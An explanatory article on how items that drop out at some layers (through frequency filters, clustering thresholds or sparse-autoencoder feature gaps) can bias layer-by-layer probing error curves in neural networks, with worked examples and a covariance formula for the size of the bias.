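# Selection Effects in Probing the Latent Representations of Deep Neural Networks

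## What a layer-by-layer probing study measures

A deep neural network computes its output in a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the numbers produced by the previous one. The numbers a layer produces for a single item, such as an image or one word in a sentence, form a vector called the item's latent representation at that layer. To find out what information these vectors carry, researchers often train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property from them. The property is usually a latent variable, something the input does not state directly, such as a word's part of speech. The researchers repeat this at every layer and plot the probe's error against the layer's depth in the network. People draw large conclusions from the shape of this error curve, for instance that information about grammar appears early in a network, or that the last layers lose something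 the middle ones had.

Such a curve can mislead if the items behind it change from one layer to the next. Suppose a study uses probes to predict the part of speech of 1,000 words at each layer of a language model. At every layer, the probes get 5% of the 800 common words wrong and 40% of the 200 rare words wrong. At an early layer, the researchers score all 1,000 words and count 40 + 80 = 120 errors, or 12%. At a deep layer, they first sort the representations into clusters (groups of vectors that lie close together) and score only the words in the largest clusters. The rare words are all in small clusters, so they drop out, which leaves 40 errors in 800 words, or 5%. The plotted error falls from 12% to 5% with depth, so part of speech seems to become easier to read from the representations, even though the probes are no more accurate on either common or rare words.

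The numbers are invented, but there is evidence for both assumptions behind them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models for the base form and inflection of words, and found that accuracy closely tracked frequency, with rarer words and inflections accounting for most of the errors. The evidence linking errors to small clusters is weaker. *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2020) trained three small networks on handwritten digits and grouped together images that activated the same neurons and received the same predicted label. The average group held three to five images and the largest about 2,000, but the misclassified images were mostly in groups of one, so keeping only the large groups would have discarded most of the errors. However, the study measured the networks' own errors rather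 than a probe's, and it grouped images by shared activation patterns rather than by distance at a single layer.

### Probes and clusters

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a general tool, and later work mostly keeps its method. The researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs labelled examples through it, and records the vector h at the chosen layer for each one. She then fits a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to those vectors, adjusting only the matrix W and the vector b. Wh + b gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. This problem is convex for a linear classifier, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum. The researcher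 counts the probe's errors on held-out examples, then repeats the process with a new probe at the next layer.

Smaller choices can also affect the error. Some layers of an image network hold millions of numbers per image, so the researcher has to reduce that number before fitting a probe. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of one network over the whole image. Language models often split a word into several pieces, and Li and Subramani used the vector of the last piece.

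Clustering is the unsupervised alternative to probing. An algorithm such as k-means groups a layer's vectors without using labels, and the researcher then checks how well the groups match known classes. The two methods can give different results. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) applied both to the same layers of image classifiers, with fine-grained subclasses as the target. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while clustering scores rose overall but with reversals. One likely reason is that each item belongs to exactly one cluster, so a small shift in its vector can move it to another. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues gave that explanation for the jagged clustering curves they found in language models in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026).

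Cluster sizes also differ widely between networks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) used density-peak clustering, which recognises two clusters only if a sufficiently sparse region separates them. In the last layer of VGG19, an older image network, very large clusters contained two-thirds of the probability mass. In a vision transformer, the same share lay in clusters of 50 to 400 data points. A rule that keeps only clusters above 400 points would therefore retain most of the data in the first network and lose most of it in the second. The same could happen between two layers of one network.

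### What researchers conclude from error curves

In an early study, Alain and Bengio put probes into ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and measured the share of held-out images that each probe misclassified. That share fell with depth, from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.94 after the first block of layers, 0.77 after the eighth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, by 0.01.

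Probe error can fall with depth even though, by the data processing inequality, a layer that receives all its input from the layer before it cannot carry more information about the label than that layer did. Alain and Bengio explained that probes measure how easily a linear classifier can extract the label. A deep layer may hold less information in total but hold the useful part in a form that is easier to extract. They also found that falling error does not prove that a network has learned. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network, the random layers alone reduced probe error from 8% to 2%.

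In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored the representations at every layer of several kinds of language model on 32 text tasks, including classification, clustering and judging sentence similarity. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They argue that middle layers have discarded noise but still keep enough of the content, while the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective. In four of the five vision transformers they tested, accuracy kept rising toward the last layer. The fifth peaked at an intermediate layer, and it was the only one trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. Skean and colleagues therefore attributed the mid-depth peak to that kind of training rather than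 to language itself.

Rizwan and colleagues tested newer models and found that layers between 40% and 60% of depth did badly on tasks that depend on meaning. The best scores came from the last few layers, though not always the very last. Both groups agree that the final layer is an unsafe default, but they disagree about which layers to use instead.

Both groups ran a common set of benchmark tasks through all layers, and there is no particular reason to suspect that items dropped out with depth. But in their papers, modest gains of 2% to 16% between layers support claims about compression, training objectives and which layer an engineer should use. The 7-point fall in the constructed example would fit within that range.

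### How much of the error belongs to the probe

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success reflects its own training as well as the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the main paper on the subject, illustrates the problem with a camera. A neural network can learn to label the objects in a camera's pictures, but this does not mean that the camera has learned to recognise them. A sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can find in a representation anything it could have found in the original input.

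The standard check is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed. For part-of-speech tagging it works as follows. The researcher draws a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gives every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. No network can have picked up these tags beforehand, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

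| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally on the real task but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. The part-of-speech probes also became more selective when trained on fewer sentences, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary tags.

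Control tasks can also change the ranking of layers. A linear part-of-speech probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspected that the identity of a word is easier to read near the input, and that the probe exploits this. They left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

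Li and Subramani found a more drastic case in BERT-Base, a small and much-studied language model. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying a word's base form fell from 86% at the start of the network to 51% at the end. Selectivity stayed between 9 and 13 points at all the depths they tabulated, so nearly the whole decline also appeared with random labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language, because the word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but must always have the same tag in a control task, so the ideal solver only memorises. An older dispute is whether a probe should be simple, so that its accuracy can be attributed to the representation, or as powerful as possible, so that it does not miss information that is there. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh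 and Baldi (2026) describe the field as still divided on this and use another common baseline, a layer of the same shape with random weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses control tasks, adapting them to probes on a model's written-out reasoning, where a probe could score well merely by detecting how far along the chain a state comes from. One of its controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers in question outperformed this control.

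None of this protects against the problem in the constructed example. The researcher computes control accuracy only on the items still in the study, so it doesn't show which items are missing. Losing those items may even change control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang point out that its ceiling is the share of test words that also occurred in the probe's training data, plus lucky guesses on the others. Rare words are most likely to be absent from the training data, so dropping them from the test raises the ceiling.

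### Items that drop out and results picked afterwards

A few definitions make the problem exact. The target population is the full set of items about which a study wants to draw a conclusion. The retained items at a layer are those still in the analysis there after every filter, and the retention rate is their share of the target population. The selection effect is the difference between the result on the retained items and the result on the target population, so far as it comes from the way items were retained:

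selection effect at a layer = error on retained items − error on target population

In the constructed example, the target population is all 1,000 words. At the deep layer, the retention rate is 80% and the selection effect is 5% − 12% = −7 percentage points. In general, the size of the effect depends on how many items are missing and how much they differ from the rest. For simplicity, the example keeps the probe fixed. If researchers filter the items before training the probe, the probe changes, and its error on the common words may change too.

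Filters do not always favour easy items. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) compares a probe's accuracy on words it met in training with its accuracy on words it did not. Very frequent words appear in practically every sample of sentences, so the method never selects them for evaluation. The paper acknowledges this and defends the choice, arguing that rare words are the interesting ones because they force a network to abstract. That is reasonable if rare words are the target population, but if the target is all words, the results contain a selection effect. A filter can also narrow the data without distorting the shape of a curve across layers. For some of their measurements, Skean and colleagues discarded passages of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) when they prepared the data. This limits what the results cover, but it removes the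 same passages at every layer.

No published study appears to address this exact selection effect in layer-by-layer probing. The evidence is scattered across research on probes, clustering in latent spaces, missing-data statistics, and neighbouring fields such as ranking systems. In work on ranking systems, *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) distinguishes between the error that surviving items inherit and the error that selection adds by changing the mix of items or the results within each group.

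Choosing layers or clusters after seeing the results is a different problem from filtering out items. If a researcher scores every item at all 24 layers of a model and reports only the best layer, no item is missing, but the reported score is probably a little too high because the choice depended partly on luck. The same problem arises when a researcher finds clusters and tests them on the same data. In the simulations of *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026), a test that did not adjust for this had a false positive rate above its nominal 5% in every setting. Fresh data or an adjusted test can correct for a choice made after seeing the results, but neither restores the rare words that a filter removed. A study that keeps only the largest clusters at each layer and then singles out the layer where they look best has both problems.

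## Finding where items drop out of the study

To calculate a selection effect, a researcher has to know which items are missing and from which layers. Items can drop out when she samples the text, extracts the vectors, runs a clustering algorithm, or decides which clusters to label or score. Each step usually has a good practical reason, so the losses are easy to overlook.

Running a filter separately at each layer, rather than once at the outset, can distort comparisons between layers. If the researcher in the constructed example had removed the 200 rare words at the outset, the error would have been 5% at both the early and the deep layer. Both figures would be 7 points too low for the target population of 1,000 words, but the curve would correctly be flat. The original curve fell only because the filter ran at the deep layer and not at the early one.

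A one-time filter shifts the whole curve by a constant amount only if the missing items differ from the rest by the same margin at every depth. If rare words became easier to decode in the deep layers and common words did not, a study of common words alone would miss the improvement. That study would still measure the same words at every layer, whereas a filter applied separately at each layer may leave different words to measure from one layer to the next.

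### Losses before the first layer

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) looked for groups of words that BERT represents similarly, without starting from linguists' categories. They drew 250,000 random sentences (about 5 million tokens) from a collection of news text and discarded words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than 10 times, and closed-class words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). That left about 210,000 tokens, roughly 4% of the sample.

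Computer memory limited how many vectors Dalvi and colleagues could cluster. Their method compares every pair of vectors, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of vectors. They put the requirement for 200,000 vectors at about 400 gigabytes. By the same scaling, all 5 million tokens would have needed about 250,000 gigabytes.

These filters remove both the most common words and the rarest. Since Li and Subramani found that probe accuracy rises with word frequency, the words above the upper limit are probably the easiest and those that occur once the hardest. Which loss matters more depends on the target population. If it is running text, losing the common words matters more, because excluding each one removes more than ten tokens, while excluding a word that occurs once removes only one. Error on the retained tokens would then probably be too high. If the target population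 is the vocabulary, with each word counted once, the missing rare words matter much more and the error could be too low.

The filters ran only once, and every layer started from the same 210,000 tokens. The clustering dropped no tokens, because the algorithm starts with each token as its own cluster and then only merges clusters. At each step it merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, until a chosen number remains. The researchers chose 1,000 clusters per layer, an average of 210 tokens each, to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. They had tried two standard methods for choosing the number but found them unreliable.

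The filters that depend on the layer came after the clustering. To compare layers, Dalvi and colleagues counted the clusters that matched a known category, such as cardinal numbers, meaning that at least 90% of a cluster's tokens carried that label. In the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, and merging the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones raised the share to 50%. A cluster that is 89% nouns does not match, so a small change in its membership can move all its tokens in or out of the matched set. The researchers wanted to measure the number of matching clusters, so the threshold did not create a selection effect in their study. It would create one if a later study trained probes only on tokens in matching clusters, because those are the tokens that BERT groups most cleanly, and they would differ from layer to layer.

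Their published dataset has a similar filter. People labelled 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, and a classifier then extended the labels to tokens in 2 million new sentences. To make the labels more precise, the researchers kept a token only if the classifier's confidence was above 0.97, and they acknowledged that this discarded some correct assignments. Anyone who trains a probe on the remaining million or so tokens is therefore using only tokens that another classifier could already label with confidence.

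Language models that write out answers bring another source of loss, because a program has to find the relevant words in the output before it can extract their vectors. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, asked models for the shortest path between points in a small tree diagram. The models had to write the path on the last line in a fixed format. The researchers then tested whether probes could recover the distances between the points from the vectors for that line. When an answer departed from the format, or the model split a label into unexpected tokens, the program could discard the example. The share of cases with usable vectors, which they call embedding coverage, varied by model:

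| Model | Exactly correct answers (%) | Embedding coverage (%) | Distance-probe error at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5 billion parameters | 22.7 | 71.9 | 1.23 |
| Reasoning, 7 billion | 70.5 | 88.6 | 0.58 |
| Reasoning, 14 billion | 88.5 | 92.4 | 0.40 |
| Chat, 1.8 billion | 2.5 | 99.1 to 100 | 1.30 |
| Chat, 7 billion | 7.1 | 99.1 to 100 | 1.34 |
| Chat, 14 billion | 17.9 | 99.1 to 100 | 1.25 |

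(The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true distances. The paper gives coverage for the chat models only as a range.)

Among the reasoning models, coverage rises with accuracy, which suggests that the missing cases are mostly ones the models handled badly. Dawes and colleagues also found that their probes worked better on examples that the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had answered exactly right. The smallest reasoning model's true error is therefore probably higher than 1.23, and the gap between it and the largest one wider than the table shows. The chat models were much worse at the task but lost almost no cases, because a wrong path in the right format still yields vectors. A comparison between the smallest reasoning model and a chat model of similar size therefore uses 72% of the cases for the reasoning model and nearly all of them for the chat model.

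These losses happen in the output text, before any layer is examined, so they affect all of a model's layers equally. The same is true of a stricter filter. To test whether the models used the information about the tree, the researchers removed it and measured the damage, but only on examples the model had originally answered correctly. That left 353 examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 13 for the smallest chat model.

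### Points that belong to no cluster

Some clustering algorithms can leave points unassigned. A popular one, HDBSCAN, looks for dense groups and usually labels the points it leaves out "noise". Its main setting, the minimum cluster size, is the number of points a dense group needs to form its own cluster. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), which applies HDBSCAN to recordings of brain activity, cautions that a "noise" label does not mean the recording itself was noisy. Likewise, a rare word may be labeled noise simply because the sample contains few similar words, even if the network represents it clearly.

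HDBSCAN can leave out anywhere from none to all of the points. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clusters the activations of neural networks that decode radio signals. On the raw activations, HDBSCAN assigned no samples to clusters. After a second algorithm reduced the number of dimensions, it assigned every sample at one layer when the minimum cluster size was three. But the results were erratic across layers and settings, and the study abandoned both approaches. An error curve for "clustered items" under such conditions would mostly reflect the settings.

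In *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) ran HDBSCAN separately at each layer of several vision transformers. They wanted to divide each layer into smaller subnetworks so that each image patch would need only part of the layer. They tried minimum cluster sizes between 0.05% and 1.5% of the sampled patches and settled on 0.6%. The networks had learned 1,000 image classes, so each class makes up about 0.1% of the patches in a balanced sample, and a cluster needs patches from at least six classes to reach the minimum size.

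If the algorithm found no clusters in a layer, Berisha and colleagues left that layer unchanged. Unassigned patches also caused no problem when the network ran, because each new patch went to the subnetwork whose average input it most resembled. A probing study that borrowed the clustering step and scored only the assigned patches would score a different set of patches at each layer, and perhaps none at some layers.

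Raising the minimum cluster size does not have a predictable effect on retention, because the algorithm may either label a small group as noise or absorb it into a larger cluster, which keeps its members in the study. Varying the minimum shows the effect. *Clustering without clusters* tests minimum sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data, records the number of clusters and the share of noise at each, and repeats the scan on independent datasets. A probing study could plot the same two curves for every layer. If the share of noise at the deep layers depends heavily on the minimum size, any result for the remaining items does too.

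### Density peaks that appear late

Density-peak clustering assigns every point, but the size of its clusters can change abruptly with depth. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, applied it to ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers, using 300 images from each of 300 classes. The algorithm estimates how densely other images surround each image and treats the local maxima as peaks. Every other image joins the peak of its nearest neighbour of higher density. The algorithm then merges two peaks if the dip between them is small enough to be a sampling accident. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo's later thesis, gives the condition for merging as

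log ρ(peak) − log ρ(saddle) < 2Z √(e(peak)² + e(saddle)²)

where ρ is the estimated density, the saddle is the densest point on the border between the two peaks, and e is the statistical error of each log density. Z sets how strict the test is, and a higher value merges more peaks.

Doimo and colleagues found a single peak at layer 34. By layer 97 there were two large peaks, in which animals and artefacts were beginning to separate, and a few others with only hundreds of images each. The two largest still contained 97% of the images at layer 142. Over roughly the last ten layers, they split into groups of related classes, such as birds or ships, and then into single classes. The adjusted Rand index rose from 0 to 0.55 over the same layers. This index measures agreement between clusters and classes, and is 0 for random groupings and 1 for a perfect match.

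In the thesis, the accuracy of linear probes on the same network rose almost linearly with depth across the 300 classes. A probe learns from labels, so it can separate two groups without the sparse region that density-peak clustering needs between them. For about 140 layers, the classes became easier for a probe to tell apart while most of the images stayed in the same few peaks. If a class has no cluster at some layer, that is therefore weak evidence that the network no longer represents it or does not yet represent it.

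Given this pattern, a minimum cluster size would bias the sample in the last layer. Suppose a researcher kept only peaks with at least 1,000 images. At layer 142 she would keep at least 97% of the data. In the last layer, a peak containing only one class could have at most 300 images, so she would discard every class that the network had separated cleanly and keep only peaks that still mixed several. The remaining images would probably be harder than average, and the error curve would rise at the end. In the constructed example the bias ran the other way, because the small clusters held the difficult words.

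Real clusters don't always support that assumption either. In the last layer of a vision transformer, the thesis found more than 12,000 of the 90,000 images in clusters of 50 to 200. The most common class made up about 86% of these clusters on average, only slightly less than the 88% in clusters of 200 to 400. A minimum size of 200 would have removed at least 13% of the images from the analysis of this network, most of them from fairly pure clusters. In Craighero and colleagues' digit networks, however, the smallest groups did hold most of the errors, so it is worth checking in each study whether small clusters contain the hard items.

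Clusters can also disappear without any loss of items, so counting the retained images would not reveal the change. At one layer of VGG19, the thesis found two clusters of 29,480 and 42,225 images, one mostly animals and the other mostly objects. The next operation in the network moved the two groups closer together without mixing them, but the algorithm merged them into one cluster, so the clustering agreed less with the division into animals and objects.

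### Concepts without a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a representation down into parts that people can interpret. Its encoder converts each vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and its decoder reconstructs the vector by adding up a direction for each active feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so only a few features are active for any one input. Researchers then describe what the inputs that activate a feature have in common. If they sort items by feature, an item whose concept has no feature of its own drops out of the study.

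In 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model. They checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared the presence of a feature with how often the name occurred in text similar to the training data. Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counted as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. Their figures imply the following approximate thresholds:

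| Features in the autoencoder | Dead features | Live features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about once in 3 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | about once in 12 million tokens |

Whether a feature counts as dead depends partly on how often its concept appears. If a feature responds only to a concept that appears on average once in 12 million tokens, and occurrences are independent, it has a more than 40% chance of staying inactive in a sample of 10 million tokens and being counted as dead.

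A network can have a concept even when the autoencoder has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. Several broader features can also identify a concept together. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to pick out New York City. Templeton and colleagues could not determine whether the autoencoder's training data or the language model's mattered, because both had learned from similar text and a concept that was rare for one was rare for the other.

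The same problem occurs with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for birds with purple underparts in which none of the four retrieved images showed one. The paper attributes this to the dataset having too few examples for the autoencoder to learn a dedicated feature.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to ordinary gradient descent, which learns rarely active features slowly. They proved that scaling the updates differently gives rare and common features the same local learning rate, and built a new kind of autoencoder, BeFOND, on this principle. On synthetic data with known features, BeFOND detected rare ones with few misses or false alarms. It also outperformed standard autoencoders on one layer of Google's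 small language model Gemma-2-2B, but nobody has a complete list of the true features in that layer, so the evidence on rare features comes from the synthetic data.

Rarity may not make a feature less reliable once an autoencoder has learned it. *C²R* (2026) examines absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one has taken its place. Among features for the 26 letters of the alphabet, those for rare letters such as Q and X showed no more absorption than those for common ones. This result does not show whether rarity prevents an autoencoder from learning a feature, because these letters already had features and even Q is far more frequent than once in a million tokens.

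Templeton and colleagues studied a single layer, so their results can't distort an error curve, but results from a study that trains a new autoencoder at every layer could. If one layer's autoencoder has 1 million live features and another's has 12 million, a concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens will probably have a feature only in the second. The concept would seem to emerge between the two layers even if the network represented it equally well in both.

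### A retention table

A researcher can collect these losses in a table with one row per layer, and should calculate every percentage relative to the target population. Dalvi and colleagues kept about 4% of the 5 million tokens they sampled, but their retention rate would have been 100% at every layer if they had started counting when they began clustering. The researcher should also define frequency bands from counts in the original data, because counts taken after filtering already reflect the losses.

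The table should include the number of classes because an average over classes silently omits any class with no items left. The number of clusters can reveal a merger like the one in VGG19. If an algorithm has a minimum cluster size, the table is worth filling in for several values of that size.

Two layers can each retain 80% of the target population but have only 60% of it in common. The researcher should therefore save a list of the items retained at each layer, as well as the percentages, and record which filter removed each of the others. These records also make it easier to rerun the analysis without a particular filter.

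The rows below use the made-up example of 1,000 words, adding a middle layer and invented numbers of classes and clusters. The last row is blank so that it can be filled in for a real study.

| Layer | Items retained | Classes retained | Clusters retained | Share of all items retained | Share of common words retained | Share of rare words retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 12 | no clustering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
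| Middle | 900 | 12 | 30 of 45 | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Deep | 800 | 9 | 20 of 70 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| | | | | | | |

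## Calculating how missing items change the error curve

A retention table shows which items are missing at each layer. To calculate how much their absence changes the measured error, a researcher also needs to know the probe's error on them. Suppose for now that she has trained one probe on the whole target population and can run it on every item, including the missing ones.

Let Y be an item's error (1 if the probe gets the item wrong, 0 if it gets it right), and let S be 1 if the study retains the item and 0 if it drops it. E[ ] stands for an average over the target population, so E[Y] is the true error. P(S = 1), the share of items with S = 1, is the retention rate. The product YS equals 1 only for a retained item that the probe gets wrong, so the error on the retained items, E[Y | S = 1], is E[YS] / P(S = 1). Subtracting the true error gives

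E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y] = (E[YS] − E[Y] × P(S = 1)) / P(S = 1) = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

The left side is the selection effect. Cov(Y, S) is the covariance of error and retention, which is negative if the study is more likely to keep items the probe gets right and positive if it is more likely to keep items the probe gets wrong. In the example of 1,000 words, the probe got 40 of the retained words wrong at the deep layer, so E[YS] is 40/1,000 = 0.04. The true error times the retention rate is 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096, so the covariance is 0.04 − 0.096 = −0.056. Dividing this by the retention rate gives −0.07, which means the deep layer's measured error was 7 percentage points too low.

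This is plain algebra, so it holds for any network, probe or filter. It applies to each layer separately, with that layer's errors and that layer's retained items. An equivalent form is often easier to use:

selection effect = share of items missing × (error on retained items − error on missing items)

For the deep layer, that is 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.40) = −0.07 again.

### Direction and size of the bias

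The bias is zero if no items are missing, or if the missing items have the same average error as the retained ones. Dropping items at random produces zero bias on average, as does filtering on something unrelated to error. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that eight language models miscounted letters in rare words about as often as in common ones, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.02. These errors were in the models' own answers rather than a probe's, but the same calculation applies, and dropping the rare words would hardly have changed the measured error. Dropping rare letters might have changed it substantially, because errors rose with the frequency of the letter in all but one of the models.

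The measured error is too low if the missing items are harder than the rest, and too high if they are easier. It can be too high when a study excludes the most common words, as Dalvi and colleagues did to save memory.

Survey statisticians usually write the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two measures of spread. In that form, the formula becomes

selection effect = ρ × σ × √((1 − r) / r)

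where ρ is the correlation between error and retention, σ is the standard deviation of the error across items, and r is the retention rate. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) calls the correlation the most critical of the three factors. If items drop out at random, the correlation tends towards zero as the dataset grows. If they drop out for reasons connected with error, it doesn't, and collecting more data in the same way only makes the wrong answer more precise.

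The last factor makes the bias large when the retention rate is low. Suppose the true error is 12% and the correlation is −0.05, which is small enough that few researchers would notice it. At a retention rate of 80%, the measured error would be 0.8 percentage points too low. At 4%, the share of tokens that Dalvi and colleagues kept, it would be 8 percentage points too low.

### Three groups of items at three layers

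In another constructed example, common items make up 60% of the target population, middling items 30% and rare items 10%. At every layer, the probe's error is 0.05 on common items, 0.20 on middling items and 0.50 on rare items, so the true error is always 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14. Layer A keeps all the items, layer B drops the rare ones, and layer C keeps only the common ones.

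| Layer | Retention rate | True error | Measured error | Covariance | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90% | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.036 | −0.04 |
| C | 60% | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.054 | −0.09 |

At layer B, the retained items contribute 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09 to E[YS]. Subtracting 0.14 × 0.9 = 0.126 leaves a covariance of −0.036, and dividing by 0.9 gives −0.04, the change in measured error from 0.14 to 0.10. At layer C, the covariance is 0.03 − 0.14 × 0.6 = −0.054, and dividing by 0.6 gives −0.09. Someone who saw only the measured errors would conclude that almost two-thirds of the error disappears between layers A and C.

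The retention rate alone is a poor guide to the bias. Layer B loses only a tenth of its items, but its measured error is still off by 4 percentage points. A layer that lost all the rare items and two-thirds of the common ones would retain half the population, and its measured error would be (0.01 + 0.06) / 0.5 = 0.14. This is correct, but only because the effects of losing hard and easy items happen to cancel out. A layer that lost all the common items and nothing else would have a measured error of 0.275, nearly double the true one.

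Selection can also hide a real change. Suppose the probe's error doubled for every group at layer C, to 0.10, 0.40 and 1.00. The true error would be 0.28, but the measured error would be 0.10 because it would cover only the common items. The measured curve would still fall from layer A to layer C while the true error doubled.

Removing the same items at every layer can still change the shape of an error curve if the difference in error between the removed and retained items varies with depth. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) provide some evidence of this from a neighbouring field in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*. They recorded one person's brain activity during about 250,000 word presentations and, for each layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, trained a decoder to match the recordings to that layer's vectors for those words. The decoders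 did best on frequent words at layers 1 and 2, while their performance on rare words levelled off around the middle of the network. A study of frequent words alone would therefore put the peak earlier than a study of rare words, even if each used the same words at every layer. These results depend on the brain recordings as well as on the network, so a probe might not show the same pattern.

### How strongly error depends on frequency

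The three-group example assumes that rare items are much harder. Much of the support for this comes from Li and Subramani, who used annotated sentences in six languages to train probes at every layer of their 25 models. Their English data contained 54,816 words with 7,848 different base forms and eight categories of inflection. They tested a linear probe and a small non-linear one with 64 hidden units on held-out words. They found the strongest link between frequency and accuracy in Turkish, and attribute this to the language's many rare word forms.

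Their breakdown by inflection lets us calculate a selection effect. The table below gives the linear probes' errors on English words, averaged over all layers, for BERT-Base and a small model from Alibaba. The Alibaba model had the highest errors on comparatives and superlatives of the 14 models in the breakdown.

| Inflection | Test words | Error in BERT-Base (%) | Error in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (%) |
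|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 3,587 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Base form of verb | 1,833 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Positive ("fast") | 1,785 | 5.4 | 7.9 |
| Plural | 1,247 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Past | 1,003 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Third person | 249 | 4.0 | 22.6 |
| Comparative ("faster") | 76 | 18.3 | 35.3 |
| Superlative ("fastest") | 52 | 24.1 | 37.0 |

The two rarest categories have by far the highest error rates, but they make up only 1.3% of the test words. By the formula, dropping both would lower the overall error from 3.6% to 3.4% in BERT-Base and from 5.5% to 5.1% in the Qwen model. In BERT-Base, the three most common categories contain about three-quarters of the words and about three-quarters of the errors, so rare categories do not account for most of this model's inflection errors. Li and Subramani's general finding that rare items account for most errors may fit base forms better, since there are thousands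 and many are rare, but the paper breaks down the base-form results only by part of speech.

The effect is much larger if the researcher averages over categories, giving each the same weight. BERT-Base's average error is then 7.9% with all eight categories and 3.5% without the comparatives and superlatives. Those 128 words make up 1.3% of the items but a quarter of the categories. Losing a small class can therefore distort this average more than it would distort one that counts every word equally.

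Small classes are not always harder. When probes identified base forms in BERT-Base, they were right on 80.5% of the 23 adverbs in the test and 63.6% of the 1,739 nouns. A small part of speech can consist of quite common words, so a retention table needs separate columns for the size of a class and the frequency of its members. All these figures are averages over layers, so they don't show whether the gap between common and rare items changes with depth.

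With a different kind of probe, error can rise with word frequency instead of falling. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, tested whether a linear probe could tell which word a BERT vector came from. They divided 24,000 words into 24 sets of 1,000 and trained one probe per set on a single example of each word. The overall error was 10%, but it was 40% for words that occurred more than 10 million times in BERT's training data and only 3% for words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, found almost the same gap, 42% against 3%, with a new sample of words. In these studies, dropping the rare words would have raised the measured error.

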